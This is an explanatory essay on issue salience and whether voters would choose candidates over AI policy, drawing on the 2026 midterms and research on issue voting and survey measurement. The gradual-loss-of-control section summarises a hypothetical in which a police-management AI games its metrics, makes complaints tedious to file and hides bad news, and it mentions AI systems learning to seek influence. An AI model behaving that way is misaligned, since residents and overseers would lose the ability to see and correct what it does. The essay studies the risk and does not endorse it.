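# Whether voters choose candidates over technology policy and AI risk

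## What issue salience is and what gradual loss of control over AI means

On 3 November 2026, US voters elected a new Congress and, in 41 local contests, decided questions about data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The side that wanted to limit or block the buildings won 40 of those contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). A week later Brent Buchanan, who heads the Republican polling firm Cygnal, described a post-election poll in which AI ranked last among the factors that drove people's votes, at about 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

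The two results are compatible because the local contests were ballot measures, in which people vote on a policy separately from any candidate. An Ohio voter could reject a data center and, on the same ballot, choose a senator based on grocery prices. Whether a dislike of data centers also affects the choice of senator depends on what political scientists call issue salience.

Some AI researchers think that people could slowly lose the ability to steer their own societies as AI systems do more of the work and make more of the decisions, without any identifiable takeover. If the danger is real, governments would have to act on it, and in a democracy voters are among the people who can make them, so it matters whether voters choose candidates over this issue.

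The elections of 3 November 2026 were midterms, which the United States holds halfway through each president's four-year term to fill the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state offices. The Democrats, in opposition to the Republican president, Donald Trump, made large gains, with a net 262 more state legislative seats by Bonatesta's early count. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

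### Issue salience

Issue salience is how much voters think about an issue and how much weight they give it when choosing a candidate. The two don't always go together. A scandal may fill the news for a month without changing anyone's vote, while farm subsidies decide the votes of a few thousand farmers and everyone else ignores them.

Researchers have not used the term "issue salience" consistently. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, traces the word "salience" to research on voting, where it meant the importance an individual voter attaches to an issue when judging candidates. Other researchers then applied it to the public as a whole, mostly measuring it by how many people name an issue as the country's most important problem. Wlezien objects that an issue can be important without being a problem. Defense, for example, may matter a great deal to someone who thinks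 it is in good shape. Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, still found the concept underspecified and at times contradictory.

The standard model of voting that Wlezien uses defines the older meaning exactly. A voter measures the distance between a candidate's position and their own on every issue, multiplies each distance by the weight they give that issue, and prefers the candidate with the smallest total. Each voter's weights sum to 1, so giving one issue more weight leaves less for the others. If a voter gives AI a weight of 0.05 and the cost of living a weight of 0.60, and distance counts proportionally, then a ten-point distance on AI adds 0.5 to a candidate's total, less than the 0.6 added by a one-point distance on the cost of living. This voter could therefore detest a candidate's AI policy and still vote for them.

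Having an opinion about AI, thinking the issue important, and choosing a candidate because of it are different things, though commentators often conflate them. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects polls that show how much they can differ. In NBC News's exit poll, a survey of people who have voted, 76% opposed a data center in their community, which is an opinion. In the same poll, 56% said that AI and data centers had played a major or even crucial part in how they voted for Congress, which is a claim about importance. In a separate national poll paid for by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote. Even the 3% figure relies on voters' accounts of their own motives, which are not always accurate.

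The gap between opinion and vote choice was clearest among Republicans. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. CBS News also infers that the opposition helped Democrats, since most opponents of data centers voted Democratic. That inference is weak on its own. By Lundry's account of the same poll, 87% of Democrats opposed a local data center, compared with 62% of Republicans, and most of those Democrats would presumably have voted for their party whatever its candidates said about data centers.

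How important people say an issue is doesn't reliably predict whether they vote on it. Niemi and Bartels, in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, examined questions from American election surveys of 1979 and 1980 that asked people how important different issues were to them. In theory, voters should give more weight to the issues they rate highly when they choose a candidate, but Niemi and Bartels found no such difference. One reason may be that, as Alex Kustov and James Dennison point out in a 2024 explainer for the political science site Good Authority, a respondent can call every issue very important.

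How an issue might affect votes also depends on whether voters disagree about the goal. On a position issue, voters want different things. Abortion is the usual American example. Some voters want it legal and others want it banned, so a candidate who takes a side wins some votes and loses others. On a valence issue, nearly all voters want the same result and judge who will deliver it. With crime, for example, candidates agree that it should fall and argue about who will bring it down.

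Wlezien notes that issues on which everyone wants the same thing register as problems only when conditions are worse than people would like. It is hard to imagine people concluding that the environment is too clean or that education is too good. When conditions are good, people can care a lot about the environment without mentioning it to a pollster.

AI policy includes both kinds of issue. Whether to build a data center outside town is a position issue, because some places want the investment, though opinion is lopsided. Keeping people in control of AI looks more like low crime, since it is hard to picture a candidate campaigning against it. But voters who agree on that goal may still not know whether anything is going wrong or which candidate would fix it. Any serious remedy would also have drawbacks, and voters could disagree over a candidate's proposal to give up some economic growth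 to keep people in control.

### Gradual loss of control

Gradual loss of control is a slow decline in people's power to steer society as AI systems take over decisions and work, without a single visible takeover. In an influential early post, *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) thought that failure would probably differ from the stock picture of an AI disaster, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

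The argument begins with trial and error, which works well for goals that people can measure quickly and easily. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. But to help Bob judge whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, the campaign would have to understand the question, because no quick measurement would give the answer. Machine learning, the method behind current AI, is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the gap between what people can achieve on measurable goals and on other goals. Firms and governments use it to pursue stand-ins for their real goals, such as profit in place of value to customers, or reported crimes in place of actual crime. Improving the stand-in also improves the real goal for a while, but under strong enough pressure it eventually becomes easier to improve the number than the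 thing it was supposed to track.

Policing is one of Christiano's examples. A hypothetical city judges its police by the number of complaints and a yearly survey of how safe residents feel. It puts an AI system that does well on both measures in charge of patrol routes, complaint forms and public messages. At first burglaries do fall. Later the system improves its scores by making complaints tedious to file and keeping bad news from nervous neighborhoods. Officials notice the first few tricks and forbid them, but after some years the system is so complicated that only another AI system can audit it, and the auditor also works toward a score. The mayor runs for re-election on the lowest complaint figures in the city's history. Residents have lost control of their police, but no one can say when it happened, and a voter who looks at the figures has no reason to be angry.

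Christiano expects the same for society at large, with perhaps no particular moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Informed people would be unsure whether things were going well, since many would be getting richer and the gradual loss of control would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. In the more violent half of the post, some AI systems come to seek influence because such behavior earns good scores in training, and a shock such as a war or a cyberattack sets off failures that no one can reverse. Everyone would recognize those failures, but by then it would be too late for voters to prevent them.

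*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and clerks who might refuse an order. This dependence is much of what keeps institutions serving people, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI systems can do the same jobs better or more cheaply, institutions will need people less and lose much of their reason to keep them content. The paper gives the example of states that live on oil revenue, which rely less on taxing their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

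This can happen without anyone planning it and without AI systems seeking power. A company that insists on human judgment in every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps its army human worries about rivals that automate theirs. One institution also cannot easily make up for the failure of another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on it just as it stops depending on their taxes. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may be prosperous and safe, and they still vote, but the important decisions no longer follow from what they or even their politicians want. In the worse outcome, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities in an economy that has little need for them.

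These claims are forecasts based on economic reasoning and historical analogy, and Kulveit and colleagues list measuring human influence among the remaining tasks. Writers also disagree about how the loss of control would unfold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, whereas the account by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require such an event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is partly political, because it would be false if voters made their governments slow AI development.

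Accounts of a gradual loss of control differ on how long it would take. Replying to comments on the 2019 post, Christiano granted that the period in which people could still change course might look brief to an onlooker, with perhaps a year between things going badly wrong and an outright takeover. Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that this intermediate period would last at all. He argued that people who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to repair the damage, while people who could no longer repair it would soon lose their remaining power. Americans elect a Congress every two years, so a loss of control as fast as Christiano's could begin and end between elections. The scenario in Kulveit and colleagues' paper would give voters more time to respond, though they would see less of the change at any one time.

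### Why elections matter here

Besides voting, citizens can press a government to act by protesting, writing to officials and going to court, and companies can lobby. Kustov and Dennison note in Good Authority that people who care strongly about an issue are more likely to contact their representatives or join a protest. An issue can therefore shape policy without changing many votes, especially where most people vote for their usual party, so the 1% in Buchanan's poll doesn't prove that politicians can ignore AI. Respondents in the same poll put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

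Still, voters can remove decision-makers in an election, which they can't do by writing letters. Kulveit and colleagues describe voting as one of the deliberate means of control, and argue that it works partly because the state needs the people who vote. If they are right, a vote about AI will have more influence while governments still depend on their citizens' work and taxes than it will afterward.

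At that early stage, voters have little more than a mood to react to. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan in 2026, found that voters' anger wasn't about any single use of AI. Mills quotes him as saying they felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". Voters who feel this way have no obvious candidate to reward or punish. Christiano had predicted this kind of vague unease and expected it to produce populist demands for reform that would mostly be badly aimed.

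## How an issue comes to affect a vote, and why few do

*The American Voter* (1960), a study of US elections by Angus Campbell, Philip Converse, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes, set out three conditions that must hold for an issue to affect a person's vote. The voter has to know of the issue, care about it at least a little, and think one party would come closer than the other to doing what the voter wants. Someone who is uneasy about AI and badly wants the government to license AI companies, but expects both parties to leave the companies alone, has no reason to prefer either party on this issue.

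Few people met these conditions, even though they aren't demanding. The four researchers asked about sixteen issues. According to *Issue Salience and Party Choice* (RePass, 1971), on each issue only 18% to 36% of the public had an opinion, had some idea of what the government was doing and saw a difference between the parties. Many of the opinions weren't firm either. Converse compared the same people's answers from 1956 to 1960 on whether to leave things like electric power and housing to private business. He calculated that about half the sample had answered at random, and another 30% had offered no opinion.

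RePass suspected that surveys had made some voters look indifferent to issues because researchers had chosen the issues and could have left out the ones those voters cared about. In the 1964 election survey, people could instead name problems in their own words, up to three that the government should take care of and up to three that it should stay out of. Interviewers then asked how worried the person was about each problem, how often they thought about it, and which party was more likely to do what they wanted. RePass kept only the problems that people were extremely worried about or thought about a lot. On most of these, more than 60% saw a difference between the parties.

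RePass then estimated how well different attitudes predicted the choice between Lyndon Johnson and Barry Goldwater, holding the other attitudes constant. On a standardized scale, feelings about the candidates had a weight of 0.39, party attachment 0.27, and the issues that people had named themselves 0.23, so issues mattered almost as much as party. But the 0.23 covers all of a person's concerns together, and issues can matter a great deal as a group even if almost any single one matters little. Racial problems and civil rights made up 21% of the problems that people named first, and no other topic reached 7%.

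This evidence may overstate the effect of issues, because someone who had already chosen Johnson might then name the Democrats as the better party on every problem. Of the 1,016 people who named more than one problem, only 106 preferred different parties on different problems. RePass took this as a sign that voters bring order to their views, but it could also happen if many of them picked the party first. Still, people did not always credit their own party. Only about 19% of the Republicans who favored civil rights thought their party would help.

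Meier and Campbell (1979), in *Issue Voting*, say an issue decides a vote only if the candidates really differ on it, the voter is right about where they stand, and the voter's opinion came before the choice of candidate. They interviewed registered voters around Syracuse, New York, three times before the 1972 election between Richard Nixon and George McGovern, and 626 people completed all three interviews. To pass the minimum test on an issue, a person had to think it important, stay on the same side of it, see at least a small difference between the candidates, and know both their positions. On the average issue, 21.2% passed, with a range from 6.8% on political corruption to 36.8% on the Vietnam War.

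About 81% of voters passed the test on at least one of the eleven issues, so most had an issue they could have voted on. A stricter test required people to be certain of the candidates' positions, place the candidates on opposite sides and give the issue the highest importance rating. Only 2.7% passed it on the average issue, and 11.7% passed it on Vietnam, where American troops were still fighting. Conditions that year favored issue voting, since Nixon and McGovern took different stands on six of the eleven issues.

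### Easy and hard issues

Some issues meet these conditions more readily than others. In *The Two Faces of Issue Voting* (1980), Edward Carmines and James Stimson called an issue easy if it is more symbolic than technical, concerns a policy's goal more than its means, and has long been part of politics. Voters can respond to an easy issue on gut feeling, but on a hard issue they have to work out what effect each policy would have. In their study of the 1972 election, they treated racial desegregation as easy and how to leave Vietnam as hard. People who voted on desegregation knew no more about politics than people who didn't vote on issues, whereas voting on Vietnam took more knowledge.

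A dispute over a data center that would use the town's water is a fairly easy issue for voters, even though it is new, because they can say yes or no without knowing how AI works. Gradual loss of control to AI is a hard issue because few voters have heard of it, the reasoning behind it is technical, and nearly everyone already agrees on the goal, so any argument would be about the means. It could become easier, but only after voters had heard the parties disagree about it for years, and under some forecasts there isn't that much time.

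### How a strong opinion can leave a vote unchanged

A formula shows how the conditions work together. It is a common variant of the weighted-distance model that Wlezien uses, but it squares each distance, so that one large disagreement counts for more than several small ones, and includes the voter's attachment to a party:

U_j = a_j − Σ w_k (x_k − p_jk)²

U_j is how much the voter likes candidate j overall, and a_j is the voter's attachment to that candidate's party. On each issue k, x_k is the policy the voter wants and p_jk is the policy the voter expects from candidate j, both on the same scale. The issue weight, w_k, is how much a disagreement on that issue matters to the voter. Σ sums the results over all the issues. The voter chooses the candidate with the highest U.

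The conditions in *The American Voter* correspond to terms in the formula. A person who has never heard of an issue has no position x_k on it, a person who doesn't care about it gives it a weight w_k of zero, and a person who sees no difference between the candidates on it assigns both the same position p.

In an invented example, a voter and two candidates have positions on two issues, each scored from 0 to 10. The voter wants strict control of AI (9) and moderate government spending to lower the cost of living (5). Candidate A is at 1 on AI and 6 on the cost of living. Candidate B is at 9 on AI, the same as the voter, and 8 on the cost of living. The cost of living has a weight of 0.60 throughout. Any weight not on these two issues falls on issues where the candidates don't differ, which can be left out.

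| Situation | U for candidate A | U for candidate B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a weight of 0.05 | −3.8 | −5.4 | A |
| AI has a weight of 0.10 | −7.0 | −5.4 | B |
| AI has a weight of 0.10, and attachment to A's party is worth 4 | −3.0 | −5.4 | A |
| AI has a weight of 0.40, but both candidates are at 1 on AI | −26.2 | −31.0 | A |

The voter has the same strong opinion about AI in every row. With a weight of 0.05, the voter picks the candidate at the far end of the AI scale over the one who agrees completely, and switches only when the weight rises above 0.075. Attachment to A's party raises that threshold to about 0.14. In the last row the voter cares a great deal about AI, but both candidates lose 25.6 points on the issue, so it doesn't affect which of them scores higher.

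The formula suits position issues better than valence issues. When both candidates promise to keep people in control of AI, a voter may still trust one of them more to do it, which is why Meier and Campbell kept such issues in their analysis. Trust can be added to the formula as another term, but it also affects the vote only if it differs between the candidates.

### Why few issues decide elections

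Finding out what candidates would do takes time, and a single vote almost never decides an election, so it is sensible for most people not to bother. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. In a study of American elections, Glasgow (1999) found that people who found it harder to become informed were less likely to give weight to any given issue, or to consider several issues at once.

Even when a problem disrupts their own lives, many people don't know where the candidates stand on it. Guntermann and Lenz's *Still Not Important Enough?* (2021) surveyed 3,704 Americans online in August 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Joe Biden clearly supported masks, while Donald Trump had ridiculed them but had also once called them patriotic. Although 69% of respondents wanted a rule requiring masks in public, only 39% rated Biden as more supportive of such a rule than Trump. Random answers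 would have produced 19%.

People who had lost a close friend or relative to the virus did a little worse, at 34% against 40% for everyone else, and their views on virus policy had almost no relation to their vote. Since the virus didn't strike at random, these figures can't show that bereavement made people less informed. But they are evidence against the idea that personal harm is enough to make an issue affect someone's vote. Of all voters who favored strong measures against the virus, 40% intended to vote for Trump.

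Trump's mixed signals explain part of this, since 56% of his own voters believed he supported masks. Guntermann and Lenz suspect that many of them projected their own opinion onto a candidate they already liked. But only about 60% of Biden's voters placed the two candidates correctly, even though they had no such conflict. Respondents did best on the border wall with Mexico and the repeal of the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law. Party leaders had been fighting over both for years, so the result fits Carmines and Stimson's view that issues become easier with long exposure.

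Party attachment is another reason few issues affect votes. Leeper and Robison's *More Important, but for What Exactly?* reports a conjoint experiment from December 2016, in which 743 Americans each judged five pairs of invented presidential candidates whose traits varied at random. People were about 22 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate of their own party than one of the other party. Candidates who strongly opposed higher taxes on the wealthy were about 8 points less likely to be chosen than those who strongly supported them. That figure averages people who liked the position with people who disliked it, so it understates how much taxes mattered to someone with a firm view. Even so, a candidate's position on one issue usually has to overcome a large partisan advantage, and party loyalty also affects what voters believe that position is.

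Even attentive voters without a party have to choose between candidates who each bundle many positions together. According to Kessel (1978), the typical American voter of 1972 sided with the Republicans on civil liberties, social benefits and involvement abroad, but with the Democrats on farming, natural resources and running the economy. Voting for either party meant giving up some of these preferences.

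Because candidates bundle positions on many issues, a majority can fail to get the policy it wants on one of them. In a hypothetical town of 100 voters, 55 want lower taxes, 45 want better services, and 70 want to block a data center. The low-tax candidate supports the data center and the other candidate opposes it. If everyone chooses a candidate based on taxes and services, the low-tax candidate wins 55 to 45 and the data center goes ahead, even though the town would block it 70 to 30 in a separate ballot measure.

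Besley and Coate (2008) explain the theory behind such cases in *Issue unbundling via citizens' initiatives*. They identify three reasons why competition between candidates may fail to give citizens the policy they want on a particular issue, all of which depend on people having one vote for a candidate who will decide many things. An initiative, a ballot measure that citizens propose themselves, lets people vote on one issue separately. Besley and Coate argue, with caveats, that this brings policy closer to what most people want.

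The theory helps explain how towns and counties could vote against data centers in 2026 while AI barely affected the choice of candidates. But the United States has no national ballot measures, so Americans who want a federal law on AI have to get it through candidates who also have positions on taxes, abortion and immigration.

Still, an issue can matter even if only a few voters care enough about it to switch candidates. In the imaginary town, at least 25 of the 55 low-tax voters want to block the data center. If six of them switched over it, the low-tax candidate would lose 49 to 51. A candidate who expects that might change position on the data center before the election, and the issue would then affect policy without changing any votes.

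### Whether voters choose by policy or adopt their candidate's policy

All of this assumes that voters form an opinion and then choose a candidate. Lenz found in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that they often choose the candidate first and form the opinion afterward.

An ordinary survey can't show whether people chose a candidate because of a policy or came to like the policy because their candidate proposed it. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed investing Social Security funds, the money behind public pensions, in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the plan. Suppose that in an October survey, people who like the plan say they intend to vote for Bush. Some may have moved to Bush because they liked the plan, while others may have already supported him and come to like the plan when they learned it was his. To separate these groups, researchers need a panel survey, in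 which they interview the same people more than once and record their opinion of the policy and their preferred candidate before the issue becomes prominent.

Lenz analyzed panel surveys from US presidential elections between 1948 and 2008 and from elections in Britain and the Netherlands. When voters learned that their favorite candidate disagreed with them, they generally kept the candidate and changed their opinion. *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), an account of the book from Lenz's university, reports that the share of people who correctly identified the parties' policies in two interviews never reached 50%. Voters did respond to how well they thought a politician had performed, for instance on the economy, and economic performance in the six months before an election predicted their votes better than performance over the whole four-year term.

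The book followed an article, *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, in which Lenz (2009) used panel data to re-examine four supposed cases of priming. Priming occurs when a campaign or the news makes people give an issue more weight in judging politicians, which raises w_k in the formula. Lenz's alternative is that people learn the candidate's position, p_jk, and then move their own position, x_k, closer to it. Both processes make opinions on the issue match votes more closely after the campaign, but only priming changes anyone's vote.

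Whether an issue affects a vote may depend on how settled people's opinions about it are. According to *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (2014), new information should often prime attitudes that have already hardened, so that they count for more in the choice of candidate. Attention to less settled preferences should instead lead people to change those preferences. On this view, a campaign about a long-standing moral conviction can move votes, while one about an unfamiliar technical proposal mostly changes opinions of the proposal.

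Lenz accepts that some voters care deeply about policy, but thinks they make up their minds before the campaign begins, so a panel survey that starts in the summer or fall would miss their decision. Meier and Campbell had the same timing problem in their study of the 1972 election. In their data, people's early choice of candidate predicted their later views on issues better than their early views predicted their later choice. They pointed out that this could happen if voters adopted their candidate's views, but also if voters chose Nixon or McGovern because of the issues in the spring and then kept hearing reasons to feel good about the choice. Their best evidence came from people who were still undecided in September. Of these, 55% went on to vote in line with their September views on the issues, 30% voted against them and 15% didn't vote.

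Leeper and Robison's experiment avoids the problem by using invented candidates, to whom people had no earlier personal loyalty. Policy positions still affected their choices, so voters can choose by policy when someone shows them the positions. In a real campaign, many never learn the positions, or learn them from a politician they have already decided to support.

Lenz's result seems most likely to hold where opinions are new and loosely held, as most people's are on AI policy. If Democratic leaders backed strict control of AI and Republican leaders opposed it, many voters would probably adopt their own party's view. Polls would then show a growing gap between the parties and a closer match between opinions on AI and votes. Both could happen with hardly anyone changing their vote, though commentators might take them as evidence that AI had become a voting issue.

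### How many votes an issue can move

A rough calculation shows how the obstacles combine:

Change in margin = share who weigh the issue × share seeing a party difference × share not already voting that way × chance of switching × net direction × 2

The margin is the gap between two candidates as a percentage of all votes. Each share is a share of the people who remain after the previous step. "Not already voting that way" means the person wasn't going to vote for the candidate they prefer on this issue. Net direction is the share of switchers who help one side minus the share who help the other. The final 2 is there because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

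Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4% of the 100,000 voters in an election give AI real weight. Of these 4,000 people, half see a difference between the parties, and 40% of that half, or 800 people, don't already support the candidate they prefer on AI. A quarter of the 800 switch, 160 toward one candidate and 40 toward the other. The first candidate's net gain is 120 voters, or 60% of those who switched. Because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, the margin changes by 240 votes, or 0.24 percentage points.

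That would decide only a very close race. Because the formula multiplies the shares, doubling any one doubles the result, and any share near zero keeps the result near zero. If 8% of voters gave weight to AI and all of them saw a difference between the parties on it, the change would be 0.96 points, with everything else the same. If 40% gave weight to AI but only 1% of those saw a difference, it would be about 0.05 points. Making more people worry about AI therefore changes few votes as long as voters see little difference between the parties on it.

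A clear difference between the parties on AI can also reduce the number of voters who would switch over it. If the voters who care about AI already belong mostly to the party they trust on it, few of them would change their vote, and raising the issue mainly gives that party's supporters another reason to vote as they already planned to. People who adopt their candidate's view during the campaign wouldn't switch either, though an October poll would count them among the voters who care about AI and see a difference between the parties.

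An issue can also affect the margin through turnout, by bringing people to the polls who would otherwise have stayed home. Each new voter changes the margin by one vote, instead of the two votes from someone switching parties. Suppose another 2,000 people care about AI and see a party difference but don't usually vote, and the issue persuades 5% of them to vote. With the same net direction of 60%, these 100 new voters add 60 votes to the margin, or about 0.06 points. That is a quarter of the effect of switching in the example, but mobilizing people may be easier than converting them, since nobody has to abandon a party.

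RePass found some support for this route in the 1964 survey. People who couldn't name any problem for the government to deal with tended to stay home on election day. People whose party attachment conflicted with their views on the issues turned out no less than others, and many of them voted for the other party.

Turnout can also fall. The voter in the last row of the table cares a great deal about AI and thinks both candidates are wrong about it. This voter has no reason to switch but may decide that voting isn't worth the trouble. A party that disappoints such people can lose votes over AI even when its opponent offers them nothing better.

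## How surveys measure the importance of an issue

Researchers can't observe the weight a voter gives an issue, so they either ask people how important it is to them or infer the weight from the choices people make when offered options. The method can greatly change the result. Differently worded questions can produce a gap as large as the one between the 56% in NBC News's exit poll and the 3% in the poll that OpenAI paid for, even if voters in both polls hold the same views.

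### The most important problem question

The oldest method is an open question, which people answer in their own words. A Gallup poll of February 2011 asked the standard version, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup (2011) says it first asked this question in 1939 and began asking it monthly in 2001. The question suggests no answers, so people who say "AI" already had AI on their minds. But someone who worries a lot about AI and slightly more about rent may look the same in the results as someone who has never thought about AI. Off and Trastulli (2025), in *Who prioritises what?*, object that researchers learn nothing about how much people care about the issues they don't mention.

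Pollsters also have to sort the answers into categories, and broad categories rank higher than narrow ones. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, a report on surveys from 2023 to 2025, counted individual terms. The most common was inflation, which only 6.1% to 7.5% of respondents named. Napolitan News (2025), which groups the answers with an AI tool, put the answers of 35% of Democrats under "Economy". An answer such as "robots taking our jobs" could count as AI in one poll and as the economy in another.

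Wlezien's main criticism of the "most important problem" question is that it mixes up how important an issue is with how badly things are going. In Wlezien's model, each issue's score is its importance multiplied by the gap between what a person wants and what they are getting, and the person names the issue with the highest score. Suppose a voter gives schools an importance of 0.30 and the economy 0.20, but thinks schools are 2 points worse than they should be and the economy 6 points worse. Schools score 0.6 and the economy 1.2, so the voter names the economy despite caring more about schools.

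The number of people who name a problem also depends on how serious other problems are. Wlezien tracked conditions from 1973 to 2000 using an index of leading economic indicators and, as a rough measure of military threat, how much Americans disliked Russia. Together these two measures accounted for 73% of the variation over time in how many people named an economic problem, and about 68% of the variation in how many named problems unrelated to the economy or foreign affairs. When the economy got worse, fewer people named defense. The series covers only 28 years, and two slow-moving measures can seem to explain more than they do, so the pattern is more convincing than the exact percentages. If it holds for AI, an economic recovery could raise the number of people who name AI without anyone becoming more worried about it.

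Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that people gave very similar answers when asked for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem", and that the answers still mostly reflected how bad things seemed. In a later study of the United States and Britain, Jennings and Wlezien (2015) found that the answers measure something very different from people's preferences on public spending. Researchers who rely on these answers will therefore underestimate how closely governments follow public opinion.

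Some respondents may name an issue only because it is prominent in the campaign. In *Measuring Issue Salience in British Elections*, Johns (2010) found that people in the 2005 British election often named a prominent campaign issue even though they knew little about it and it had little influence on their vote. News coverage isn't always enough to produce this effect. Events in Egypt dominated the news in early 2011 but weren't among the top ten problems in Gallup's February poll.

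The words "this country today" in the standard question are a further difficulty when measuring concern about a slow danger like gradual loss of control. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, randomly assigned Americans to different versions of the question in September 2009. With the standard wording, 1% named global warming or the environment, and 49% named the economy or unemployment. When the question was about the world instead of the country, 7% named the environment, and when it was about the world in the future, 14% did. When the question asked for the most serious problem the world would face if nothing were done to stop it, the environment came first, at 25%, and the economy fell to 10%. In a telephone survey two months later, 2% named the environment with the standard wording and 21% with this last version.

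Gradual loss of control is also mostly a future problem and isn't confined to one country, so the standard question would probably miss much of the concern about it. The longer wording isn't necessarily a better guide to votes, because people can believe that a problem is the most serious one the world will face and still vote based on food prices.

### Lists and ratings

Many pollsters instead show people a list and let them pick one issue or several. This saves the work of sorting answers, but an issue that few people would have thought of gets more support when it is on the list, and more still if people can pick two. The pollster can also change the ranking by splitting the economy into jobs, prices and taxes, or by combining AI with online privacy. *Measuring What Matters*, a report by the British think tank Labour Together, warns that small changes in wording can affect the result as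 much as people's priorities do.

Until June 2025, YouGov's long-running poll asked Americans how important each issue was and then had them choose among the issues they had rated equally. Since then it has shown them the whole list at once, so an apparent change in priorities that summer could have come from the new format.

In rating questions, people judge the importance of each issue separately. In a Pew Research Center survey (2016), 84% of registered voters said the economy was "very important" to their vote, compared with 80% for terrorism, 75% for foreign policy, 74% for health care, 72% for gun policy and 70% for immigration. Respondents could rate every issue "very important", so these figures can't show which issue would decide a person's vote if their concerns favored different candidates.

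Ratings are useful because they cover issues that a person would never put first, and they can track change. The Pew Research Center (2012) found that the share of voters who called energy policy very important fell from 77% in 2008 to 55% in 2012, while the economy stayed at 87%. People also rarely give every issue the same rating. In surveys from six European countries, Off and Trastulli found only five respondents who did so for all twelve issues. But Off and Trastulli still compared "high" ratings with all the rest, partly because people hesitate to call an issue unimportant even when they care little about it.

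*Measuring Individual-level Issue Importance with Repeated Binary-choice Questions* proposes forcing trade-offs by repeatedly asking people which of two issues is more important. A statistical model then estimates each person's priorities from their choices. The method still depends on people knowing what matters to them.

### Questions about candidates and reasons

Advocacy groups often want a figure about votes, so they ask people whether they agree with a statement such as "I would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports strict rules for AI companies." The statement doesn't mention the candidate's party or other positions, so the answer shows whether people like the policy when they don't have to give up anything else for it. People can agree even if they already planned to vote for such a candidate, or if their chance of switching has only gone from 1% to 2%.

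Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. A pollster can check for this by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 65% of one half say they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports strict rules, and 45% of the other half say the same about a candidate who opposes them. The two figures total 110%, so at least a tenth of people would apparently agree with both statements. Readers of a press release that gives only the 65% figure would not see this overlap.

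After an election, pollsters can ask people why they voted as they did. The Pew Research Center used an open question about the 2018 congressional elections to ask people the main reason they had chosen their party's candidate. IVN's *In The Midterm U.S. House Elections, Policies Took a Backseat to Partisanship* reports that the most common answers from both sides were about the parties or Donald Trump. Among people who voted for a Democrat, 36% cited opposition to Trump, the Republican Party or its candidate. Pollsters would have missed this if they had offered a list of issues, because such lists don't usually include party loyalty or dislike of a president.

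People can't always explain their own choices, and someone who voted out of habit may later cite a policy as the reason. Asking voters for their main reason also misses issues that were secondary but still decisive. A voter might answer "the economy" even though they would have chosen differently if not for a disagreement over AI. Most respondents were also never going to switch candidates, while a close election depends on the few who might.

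### Conjoint experiments

Conjoint experiments, like Leeper and Robison's with invented presidential candidates, avoid asking people to explain their choices. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2019), in *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, used this method to compare 34 issues in Britain. In January 2018, 6,070 people each picked the policy they preferred from five options on each of seven issues. They then chose between two candidates three times, and the researchers described each candidate's positions on three of those issues.

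Knowing people's own positions is essential. If half the public wants to allow a policy and half wants to ban it, and everyone votes on that issue alone, then a candidate who supports the policy gains as many votes as they lose. The average effect is zero, even though the issue decides every vote. Hanretty and colleagues therefore measured how much support a candidate lost by moving away from each person's preferred policy. They summarized the importance of an issue as

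χ = Σ_k Σ_m π_k π_m |ψ_k − ψ_m|

Here π_k and π_m are the shares of people who prefer policies k and m. The researchers used people's choices to estimate |ψ_k − ψ_m|, the support a candidate loses by offering one of these policies to someone who wants the other. χ is therefore the average penalty people would impose on a candidate who held the view of a randomly chosen fellow citizen.

Britain's relationship with the European Union scored 0.84, as might be expected while Britain was negotiating its departure. The death penalty scored 0.85, although Britain had abolished it for murder in 1969 and the main parties had ignored it in the 2017 campaign. When the same people answered an open question six months earlier, after three terrorist attacks in four months, 31% named Europe and 13% named terrorism. A conjoint experiment can therefore find issues that would affect votes if the parties disagreed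 about them, even though the most important problem question would usually miss them.

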